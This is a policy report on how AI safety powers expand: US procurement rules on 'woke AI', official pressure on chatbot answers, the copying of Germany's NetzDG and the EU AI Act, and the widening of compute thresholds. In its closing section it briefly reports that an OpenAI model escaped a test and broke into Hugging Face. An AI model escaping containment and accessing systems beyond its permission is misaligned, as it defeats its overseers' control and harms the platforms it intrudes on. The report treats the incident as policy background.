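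In 2025 the British and American governments both narrowed the remits of their AI safety institutes. In February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

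But CAISI kept examining political content. In its AI Action Plan the next month, the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models had echoed misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Users and government buyers have good reason to want to know this, and publishing a test result does not ban anything. But an institute set up to test for dangerous capabilities now also has a method for scoring political answers. The action plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for managing AI risks.

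### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

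The order applies only to what the government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also allows exceptions for national security systems.

The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025. A vendor must normally provide:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, system or training data
- instructions for users
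- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Agencies can ask for more information when they need it, such as bias test results or details of the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, but they should avoid demanding a model's weights. The guidance required agencies to update their procurement rules by 11 March 2026 and to make compliance a condition of payment. Under the order, a vendor that fails to correct a violation may have to pay for the removal of its model.

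These requirements are much lighter than China's. The guidance has no compulsory question bank or pass mark, and a vendor can meet much of the neutrality principle by disclosing how it shaped the model. Public servants also have a legitimate interest in neutrality, because an official who asks a chatbot to summarise research on immigration should get an accurate summary whichever party is in office.

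The order's weakness is its definition of neutrality. It singles out only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it calls destructive, and all its examples of biased answers lean left. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts might reasonably conclude that a conservative bias is less risky than a progressive one.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, was an early test of the order. It had praised Hitler in posts on X two weeks before Trump signed the order. In August 2025 advocacy groups urged the budget office to keep Grok out of government, arguing that it failed both principles. In September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, agreed to offer Grok to all of them for 42 cents each. The agreement shows that the order did not automatically exclude a model with a recent record of extreme answers. It does not prove that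 the government applied a double standard, because the budget office had not yet issued its guidance and xAI had corrected the instructions it blamed for the posts.

In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, the philosopher Michael Gregory argues that the "woke" label made it politically harder for companies to keep basic ethical protections. That is plausible, but he does not name a company that lost a contract or removed a protection because of the order. His main example is Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was about military use.

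### Letters about chatbot answers

Some American officials have complained directly to companies about particular answers. After Kamala Harris became a presidential candidate, Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states. In August 2024 five secretaries of state, who run elections in their states, wrote to Musk about the error. Later that month X changed Grok to direct people with election questions to Vote.gov.

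Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wrote to Google in October 2025 after its model Gemma invented a rape allegation against her. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model, though developers could still use it in other ways. Google said it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions.

Both complaints were about false statements that could do harm, and Blackburn might have had a claim for defamation. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, objected instead to an opinion. In July 2025 he demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer-protection law. Microsoft's Copilot had in fact declined to produce a ranking. Bailey left for a job at the FBI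 that September without announcing a lawsuit over the answers.

Congress has also investigated whether the Biden administration pressured AI companies to restrict what their models could say. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with Biden officials on the subject. The committee is not known to have found a case in which an official forced a company to change a chatbot's answers.

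### What the First Amendment allows

The order on "woke AI" is a buying rule, which binds only companies that sell to the government. A test like China's is a release condition, which binds every company that wants to offer a model to the public. Bailey's demand was informal pressure on the companies to change their models' answers, because no law governed how the models ranked presidents. American courts give the government the most freedom when it is buying.

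An agency can choose a chatbot for its staff much as it chooses a textbook or a translator, and can specify what it wants the chatbot to do. It has less power over what the seller does elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight HIV, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. By the same reasoning, the government could probably require neutrality in the model it buys but not in the one the company sells to everyone else. (Punishing a contractor for its own public criticism raises a separate problem, which Anthropic's lawsuits tested.)

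That line may be hard to maintain. A developer can give the government version of a model different instructions, but training a separate model is expensive. If the developer changes the underlying model to satisfy federal buyers, the public gets the change too, even though no official ordered it.

A release condition based on political content would almost certainly be unconstitutional if a court treats a model's answers as protected speech. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a state may not force private companies to change the mix of speech they present just to improve ideological balance. Courts are even more suspicious of rules that require official permission to speak. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, prove their case and allow a prompt decision by a judge.

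A rule against releasing models that give working instructions for a nerve agent would have a much better chance. It would target a serious physical danger, and officials could apply it without asking which side an answer favoured. It might still fail if its wording were vague or if officials could delay a release indefinitely.

Courts have also not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule. Even if the software has no rights, its developer might have a right to choose what it says, and users might have a right to receive its output.

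Officials may criticise a chatbot's answers and try to persuade a company to change them, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The Supreme Court established this in 1963, in a case about a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court unanimously confirmed the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Blackburn's letter looks more like persuasion, though a senator's displeasure always carries some weight. Bailey's demand for records, which cited consumer-protection law, was closer to a threat.

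Users would have trouble enforcing this rule. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said that Biden officials had pressured social media companies into removing their posts. They lost because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals. A chatbot user would find this even harder to prove, because a developer can change a model's answer without deleting anything or telling anyone. The company would know about the pressure, but it might rather change the answer than sue a government that regulates it and buys its products. The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish and explain how they respond to government requests that affect what their models say. Those disclosures would give users some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

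## Do illiberal governments copy the safety laws of democracies?

China's government wrote its own rules on what chatbots may say. Other governments have cited a democracy's law when restricting online speech, and several cited the same German law. If governments cite AI laws in the same way, even a carefully drafted EU law could do harm in countries whose courts and regulators the EU cannot influence.

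### The German law

In 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived, German ministers pressed Facebook to remove hate speech that was illegal under German law. Technology companies agreed to a voluntary code, but the government thought they did too little and decided to legislate.

The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), usually called the Network Enforcement Act or NetzDG, applied to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It listed about twenty existing sections of the criminal code and created no new speech crimes. The listed sections included those on incitement to hatred, Nazi symbols, terrorist groups, threats, insult and defamation of religions.

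The network had to remove a post within 24 hours of a complaint if the post was "manifestly unlawful". It generally had seven days to remove other unlawful posts, and longer if their legality depended on disputed facts. For example, it would normally have had a day to remove a post displaying a swastika in praise of Hitler, but it could leave up a post accusing a named shopkeeper of fraud while it asked the author for evidence.

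The Act set fines of up to €5 million for failing to run a proper complaints procedure, and a cross-reference to another statute raised the maximum for companies to €50 million. Officials needed a court to agree that a post was unlawful before they could base a fine on it. Networks also had to give users reasons for each decision and publish reports twice a year.

Critics objected that 24 hours was too short for a legal judgement, and that a company facing a large fine would delete anything doubtful. In the first half of 2020, YouTube removed 23% of the items that people reported under the Act, Facebook 38% and Twitter 16%. These figures do not show how many of the removed items were lawful. Germany's justice minister saw no evidence that networks were removing lawful posts, but the networks did not publish what they deleted, so outsiders could not check.

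In June 2020 the Bundestag also voted to expand the Act by making networks send certain criminal posts, with the users' IP addresses, to the federal police. A law written to get posts removed would then also supply data for investigations. Germany repealed most of the Act in May 2024, after the EU's Digital Services Act began to regulate the same subject.

### Counting the copies

By then other countries had long since passed their own laws. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) counted 13 countries, as well as the EU, that had adopted or proposed something similar. The report was written for Justitia, a Danish think tank that campaigns for free speech. A sequel with the same title (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) added 11 more countries. Justitia had added Egypt in between, which brought the total to 25. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classed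 only four of the 25 as free.

The two studies looked for laws "broadly similar" to NetzDG, mainly ones that make platforms responsible for what users post. They compared deadlines, grounds for removal and who could order it, but set no minimum number of shared features, so the total includes some laws that only loosely resemble NetzDG. Egypt's law, for example, sets no deadline for removing posts, and Cambodia began work on its cybercrime bill in 2010, seven years before Germany passed NetzDG.

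The number of governments that mentioned Germany is more informative. Officials or legislators cited NetzDG in nine of the first 13 countries, and the second study found references in four of its 11 (Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey), for a total of 13 out of 25.

Some of the others borrowed indirectly. A Nigerian senator was accused of plagiarising Singapore's law on online falsehoods, and Singapore's government had cited Germany's NetzDG while preparing that law. Honduran legislators cited both Germany and Venezuela. Venezuela's law gave networks six hours to remove hate speech and set prison terms of up to 20 years for inciting hatred.

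### Russia, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan

Less than two weeks after the Bundestag passed NetzDG, members of Vladimir Putin's party introduced a bill to make social networks remove unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. The bill cited the German law as a precedent, and Reporters Without Borders called it a "copy-and-paste".

In March 2019 Putin signed two laws that went much further, penalising the spread of "unreliable information" and "blatant disrespect" for the government or its symbols. A state agency could tell an online publication to remove such material and have internet providers block the site if it refused. The German law applied to a list of existing crimes and required a court ruling before officials could fine a company over a post's content. Under the Russian laws, an official decided what was false or disrespectful, and Mchangama and Fiss found no independent review of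 those decisions.

Turkey's parliament passed its law in July 2020. "We looked at Germany as our starting point," a government spokesman said. The law requires networks with more than a million daily users to appoint a local representative and to respond to user complaints and court orders within 48 hours.

This last requirement had a German model in NetzDG, which made networks name someone in Germany to receive court papers and answer police requests. But if a network refused, Turkey could slow its traffic until the site was almost unusable. Turkey fined the large platforms in late 2020, and in January 2021 it banned advertising on those that still had not agreed to appoint a representative. Twitter, one of them, agreed that March to set up a local entity. In October 2022 parliament made spreading false information a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

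Turkey kept a role for judges, so a clause-by-clause comparison would make its law look closer to Germany's than it is. A small group of special criminal courts handles most of these orders. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, criticised those courts in 2017, partly because appeals went only to other judges of the same kind.

Kyrgyzstan's government cited Germany, France and Britain in support of a bill against false information. Parliament approved the bill in June 2020, but the president sent it back and asked for a review of its effect on human rights. His successor signed a version in August 2021. It let officials block websites without a judge's permission. They used it in October 2022 to block the website of Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service over a video about fighting on the border with Tajikistan, and in 2023 to block the investigative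 site Kloop.

Other copied laws have had less effect. Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act of January 2024, which borrowed from Singapore's, created a commission with power to order posts removed, but the commission still had no members at the end of that year. Within weeks of passing its Anti-Fake News Act, Malaysia used it to convict a man who claimed in a video that police took 50 minutes to reach a shooting. Police said they took eight. A new government repealed the Act in 2019.

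France's parliament passed the Avia law, which also had a 24-hour deadline, but the Constitutional Council struck down its main provisions in June 2020, before they took effect. The council objected that companies had to judge posts without a court, and so quickly that they would delete lawful ones. *The NetzDG and the Avia Law* (Lewis, 2023) describes the version that replaced it as much less stringent than Germany's law.

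### Did the German law make a difference?

The subtitle of both Justitia studies claims that Germany "accidentally" created a prototype for global censorship. This could mean that NetzDG caused repression that would not otherwise have happened, made repression easier, or gave governments a good excuse for it.

The evidence for the first claim is weak. Russian prosecutors had been able to get websites blocked without a court order since 2014, and the 2019 law on false information extended that procedure. Turkey had blocked Wikipedia for almost three years before its 2020 law, and in the first half of 2019 it asked Twitter to remove more content than any other country did. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of the governments they studied already had draconian restrictions and might have tightened them anyway.

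There is much better evidence that illiberal governments use democracies' laws as excuses than that they copy them. Malaysia's communications minister defended the country's ban on fake news by saying that Germany had an "anti-fake news law". This was wrong, because the German law, NetzDG, applied only to a list of crimes that did not include false news. A Philippine senator's bill also linked NetzDG to fake news. These politicians could use Germany's reputation to answer critics, even though they had little use for the text of its law.

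NetzDG may also have made censorship easier. A ministry that copies a deadline and a complaints system has less to draft, and Western governments find it awkward to condemn something their ally does. Daphne Keller of Stanford University argued that once platforms have built tools to filter speech for one government, others will want to use them. Turkey's local-representative rule is the most plausible case, because Turkey took a German requirement and used it to put pressure on foreign companies, although it added the threat to slow their traffic itself.

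To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need dated drafts and comparison countries. If the German law caused repression, governments with no earlier plans for such a law should have started drafting after 2017, and arrests or removals should have risen faster there than in similar countries that did not copy it. If the German law only made repression easier, governments with existing plans should have moved sooner or won more cooperation from platforms. If it was an excuse, officials should have first cited it late in the process, perhaps in a minister's speech after the bill was finished, and repression should have grown at the same rate in countries that never mentioned it.

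The Justitia studies could not run such a test because they covered only countries that had passed or proposed similar laws, and left out governments that knew about NetzDG and did nothing. On present evidence, NetzDG probably helped some governments justify what they already wanted to do, and may have helped a few do it more effectively.

### Borrowing from the EU AI Act

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have both passed general AI laws that resemble the EU's. Vietnam's took effect on 1 March 2026, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes many of its concepts as taken from the EU AI Act. Kazakhstan's law came into force on 18 January 2026. Khamidullina calls it the first of its kind in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc that includes Russia.

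Like the EU, Vietnam sorts AI systems by risk, separates the duties of providers from those of deployers, and requires checks on high-risk systems before use. The law, officially translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit children and other vulnerable groups. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has similar bans.

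| | EU AI Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Banned if it leads to unrelated or disproportionate ill-treatment | No specific ban | Banned unless another law allows it |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific ban | Banned without consent unless another law allows it |
| Political or security content | No general ban | Bans falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order | Bans any output that other laws prohibit |
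| Main supervisor | National authorities that must act independently; the Commission for general-purpose models | Ministry of Science and Technology | A central government body |

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. Vietnam's definition also includes events that risk significant harm to "public order", and officials there may order a system's suspension or recall after a serious incident. If a chatbot told users where a protest over land seizures would take place, an official could call this a risk to public order and have the chatbot suspended under a clause worded as a product-safety rule.

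The Vietnamese law also requires AI to respect the country's "cultural values", without defining them. But the final law is milder than the government's draft in one respect, because it dropped a separate "unacceptable-risk" class. Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* reported in November 2025 that this class would have banned systems that might cause serious, irreparable harm to public order or national security. The final law also requires officials' demands for information to be necessary and proportionate.

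Kazakhstan's AI law has no morals clause, but it bans outputs that other laws prohibit, so a morals clause passed in another law would apply to AI too. The country already punishes people for knowingly spreading false information, so a developer could break the AI law because of a rule that has nothing to do with AI. Tengrinews' *ChatGPT under control* quotes a member of parliament listing emotion detection and social scoring among the law's bans. The law does ban both, except in "cases provided for by the laws". Its ban on emotion detection is wider than Europe's, which covers only workplaces and schools, but parliament can exempt the police in any later law.

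Neither law assigns supervision to a body independent of the government. Vietnam requires the organisations that test high-risk systems to be independent, but not the ministry above them. The EU's Act exempts military and national security uses, and Vietnam's law has a similar exemption. In most EU countries, courts and parliaments can still examine how the security services use AI, whereas in Vietnam, a one-party state, the Communist Party controls both the courts and the legislature.

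It is too early to call this a repeat of NetzDG. No political use of either AI law is known, and Vietnam gave most systems already in operation until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 for those in health, education and finance. Both governments also had domestic reasons to legislate. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* traces the law to Communist Party goals for science and technology, and much of the law's text concerns computing infrastructure, funding and training. Vietnamese officials had little need for an AI law to censor websites, because the country's 2018 cybersecurity law already let them order platforms to remove "propaganda" against the state within 24 hours. The new law is more useful for censoring chatbots, because a chatbot can give every user a different answer and there is no single post to remove.

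### Which features travel badly?

Duties on companies are easy to copy. A 24-hour deadline or a requirement to appoint a local representative works wherever a government can threaten a company with fines or blocking. But the safeguards in NetzDG depended on German institutions. Requiring a court ruling protects a company only if the judge can rule against the government. France's Constitutional Council did so, but many Turkish judges would hesitate to.

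Broad terms such as "public order" are also easier to abuse when an illiberal government copies them, because the official who applies them decides what they mean. Defining harm by reference to a country's other laws carries the same risk, though less obviously. NetzDG did this with a list of crimes, which made it fairly narrow in Germany, although the list included insult and defamation of religions. A government that copies the method would refer to its own criminal code, which may cover much more speech. Kazakhstan's clause on prohibited outputs also relies on other laws, but does not list the offences.

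Legislators in a democracy can define the harms they want to prevent specifically enough that a government copying the law would have to rewrite the definitions before using it against its critics. They cannot supply that country with independent courts, and its government could still claim to be following Europe's example. But anyone who compared the two texts could show that it had changed the definitions.

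## Do fixed compute and capability thresholds widen over time?

Several AI laws apply to models above a fixed size. Because developers keep building larger models, even a precisely worded law can cover more companies each year without anyone amending it. This can lead to mission creep that no official decided on. But a fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models that developers have learned to build more efficiently.

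A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By this rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

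Legislators use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an official can check it without judging the model's outputs. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models. But compute does not measure danger directly, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) treats it as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny.

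### Who can move the lines

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessments and incident reports. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. National Law Review explains that SB 53's most demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, as did the reporting duty that Biden imposed in 2023.

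The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's legislature kept the decision for itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A later analysis from the California Legislature says the state's Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this review as a response to "scope creep".

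In Europe, the pressure so far has been to raise the threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who often warns about catastrophic risks from AI, also supported a revision, so the demand did not come only from industry. But the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, four months before it could start enforcing these rules, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

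### The falling cost of crossing a line

If a training run just large enough to cross a fixed compute threshold costs $100 million today, and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, then in six years a dollar would buy about 7.2 times as many operations and the same run would cost about $14 million. A threshold that only giant companies can afford to cross today would then apply to fairly small start-ups.

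Recent data suggest the cost is falling faster than this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the $100 million run would cost about $9 million after six years. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate gives a range of roughly $5 million to $16 million, which includes the result of the 2.1-year assumption.

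Three years of data are a limited basis for a six-year projection. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Chips are also only part of the cost of training, which includes electricity and staff.

Developers may cross the legal lines even sooner, without buying more chips, if they switch to less precise numbers. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch's measure corrects for this by counting the two as equal performance, but the laws count operations regardless of precision.

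### How many models will cross?

Kumar and Manning projected that the AI industry's total computing power would grow about fourfold a year. They estimated how much of it would go into training released models and divided that amount among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold, with 90% intervals in brackets.

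| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's projection is similar to Kumar and Manning's for the near future but steeper later. Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, whereas Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 by the start of 2029.

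Actual counts fit the forecasts so far, but they are a weak test. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24, but the forecasters had set the size of that year's largest model to match the real one. By April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. Later models are harder to count because leading developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Epoch looked for candidates from lesser-known developers by finding models whose benchmark scores matched those of models known to be above the threshold.

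These figures count models, not regulated companies. One developer may have many models, and a model available only in China would fall outside both European and American law. The forecasts probably also miss some models, because they rely on a database of notable ones. A company that modifies someone else's large model could acquire duties too, which would add to a regulator's work.

Whether this growth is a problem depends on why the law covers these models. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 will probably be at least as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ in 2025. If the older model needed oversight because it might help someone make a weapon, the newer one needs it too, and the law should cover all two hundred such models. But if legislators meant to cover only a handful of models whose abilities nobody yet understood, the law applies more broadly than they intended.

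The EU's AI Act leans towards the narrower aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them, which becomes less accurate as the most advanced models improve. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to persuade the Commission.

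### Fifty years at $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972 to help investigators follow criminal money, and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency, the equivalent in 2023 would have been $72,880. Cash deposits large enough to be reported once suggested unusual wealth, but banks may now have to report the proceeds from the sale of a used car.

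Inflation took 51 years to erode the cash threshold that much, but at the rate Epoch measured, cheaper chips would erode a compute threshold by the same amount in about five years.

Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026) cites a lawmakers' letter giving the 2025 total as about 21.5 million. GAO found that a reporting threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

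Law enforcement agencies used the Treasury's database to access about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This is only a rough measure of use, because some agencies search copies on their own systems, and an officer who downloads thousands of reports at once may read very few. When GAO included agencies' own systems, it found that in 2023 agencies accessed fewer than 3% of the decade's reports.

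Law enforcement agencies still want to keep the reporting threshold where it is. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% of agencies thought raising it would make fighting crime harder, and 52% thought lowering it would help them. The reports can reveal a suspect's bank accounts, and criminals who split up deposits to avoid being reported may attract attention by doing so. But about 90% of agencies said they could have used banks' reports of suspicious activity instead, though sometimes less efficiently.

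The Treasury could have raised the reporting threshold by regulation at any time. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that the Treasury could substantially reduce the number of reports without jeopardising law enforcement. Congress later ordered a review of the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had not delivered it by July 2024. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that his department was still working on increases (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). Banks are rich and well organised, yet they have failed to get the threshold raised, which suggests that AI companies may not easily shed rules they dislike.

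Officials have also deliberately widened cash reporting. In March 2025 the Treasury lowered the reporting threshold to $200 for businesses such as cheque cashers in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border, to help it track drug cartels, according to Reason's *Taking $200 Out of an ATM Should Not Trigger Federal Financial Surveillance* (2025). Such an order lasts at most 180 days, but the Treasury has kept issuing new ones. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes the latest, which runs until March 2027. Its threshold is higher, at $1,000, and it no longer covers California, but it does cover parts of the county that contains Albuquerque, more than 200 miles from the border.

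Some attempts to lower a threshold fail. In November 2026 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 proposal to lower the threshold for collecting information on cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (The Block, *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal*, 2026).

American merger law shows how to avoid this problem. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government. Congress set the main threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there until 2000, when it raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments for economic growth starting in 2005. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. Officials calculate and publish the new figure each year but cannot choose the amount. A Senate bill would similarly raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose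 raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025)).

### When the line is too high

A compute threshold can also leave out models that legislators would have wanted to cover. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a third of the computing power needed to cross the EU's threshold, yet it beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly six times as much as V3.

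Developers achieve this with better training methods and data, and sometimes by training a small model on a larger one's answers. They can also let a finished model work on a question for longer. That takes more computing power, but only after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold.

Officials may therefore have an honest reason to lower a threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP turned out in 2028 to be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, California's law would not cover it, and the Department of Technology would have a good case for recommending a threshold of 10²⁵. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the change would raise the number of models above the threshold from 81 to 165. Most of the additional models might pose no such danger. An official who only wanted power over more companies could make the same recommendation and give the same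 reason.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission little guidance on whether to raise or lower its thresholds, so the Commission could defend either. Under Article 51, it must consider developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" when it amends them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, because a small model can now do more, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise them if the aim is to regulate only the biggest developers.

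### How much discretion should officials have?

Legislators can correct a fixed line in several ways, and the ones that follow danger most closely tend to give officials the most discretion.

| Remedy | Main weakness | Officials' discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Index the line to the cost of computing | Misses small, efficient models | Low once legislators choose the index |
| Cover only models close in size to the largest | Drops older models that are still dangerous | Low, if officials know how large the largest is |
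| Add a revenue floor | Misses well-funded companies with few sales | Low |
| Test what a model can do | Depends on the choice of test and pass mark | High |
| Let officials update the line | Officials may do nothing or act selectively | High |

Indexing is harder for computing than for mergers because the statistics are less settled. If a threshold of 10²⁶ operations rose at Epoch's central growth rate, it would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁷ after six years, but across Epoch's 90% interval the figure ranges from about 6 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷. Legislators could avoid choosing a statistic by setting the threshold in dollars. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more of the models above 10²⁶ operations,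 including any that were still dangerous.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that rises with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, although the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. But if one company trained a far larger model, its competitors' next models might fall outside the law despite being as dangerous as the ones it already covered. This sort of threshold suits a law about unfamiliar abilities better than one about help with weapons.

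Revenue floors protect start-ups and universities, and officials can check them against a company's accounts. But an AI company can raise billions of dollars from investors before it has much revenue. Under SB 53, such a company would avoid the heaviest duties even if it trained the largest model in the world. Inflation will also slowly lower the real value of SB 53's $500 million floor unless the legislature adjusts it.

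A capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do, is the type of threshold most directly tied to the danger. It can still cover more models over time, because an ability that is rare one year may be common the next. In Anthropic's own tests, some of its weaker models could also reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so a law covering every model with that ability would have applied to them too.

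Capability tests also leave officials to decide which abilities matter. The American government's hacking benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the government has changed it. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the number of business users. A faulty model could cause more harm if it is widely used, but this criterion also gives the Commission a reason to designate a successful product that is no more capable than its rivals.

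Letting officials update a threshold is the quickest remedy in theory, but the Treasury had that power over the cash threshold for fifty years and did not use it to keep up with inflation. Legislators who worry more about expansion than delay could let officials raise a threshold on their own but require a vote to lower it. A vote would be too slow if a small model suddenly proved dangerous, so they might also allow a temporary order against that model. The order would leave the threshold unchanged for everyone else, but as with the order against Fable 5, people would ask why officials had chosen that company.

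## How can a law confine an AI safety power to its purpose?

Once a threshold has determined which companies an AI safety power covers, the rest of the statute determines what officials may do to them. Loose wording there has caused much of the trouble described so far. London's police could search people without suspicion because the law only required a senior officer to think it "expedient", and the Pentagon could exclude Claude because the word "manipulate" can apply to what a supplier does to its own product. Legislators can tighten several parts of a law, including the harm it covers and the punishment for officials who misuse it. Most of these changes also make the power slower to use or leave some danger uncovered.

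### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shutdown bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also cites the action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

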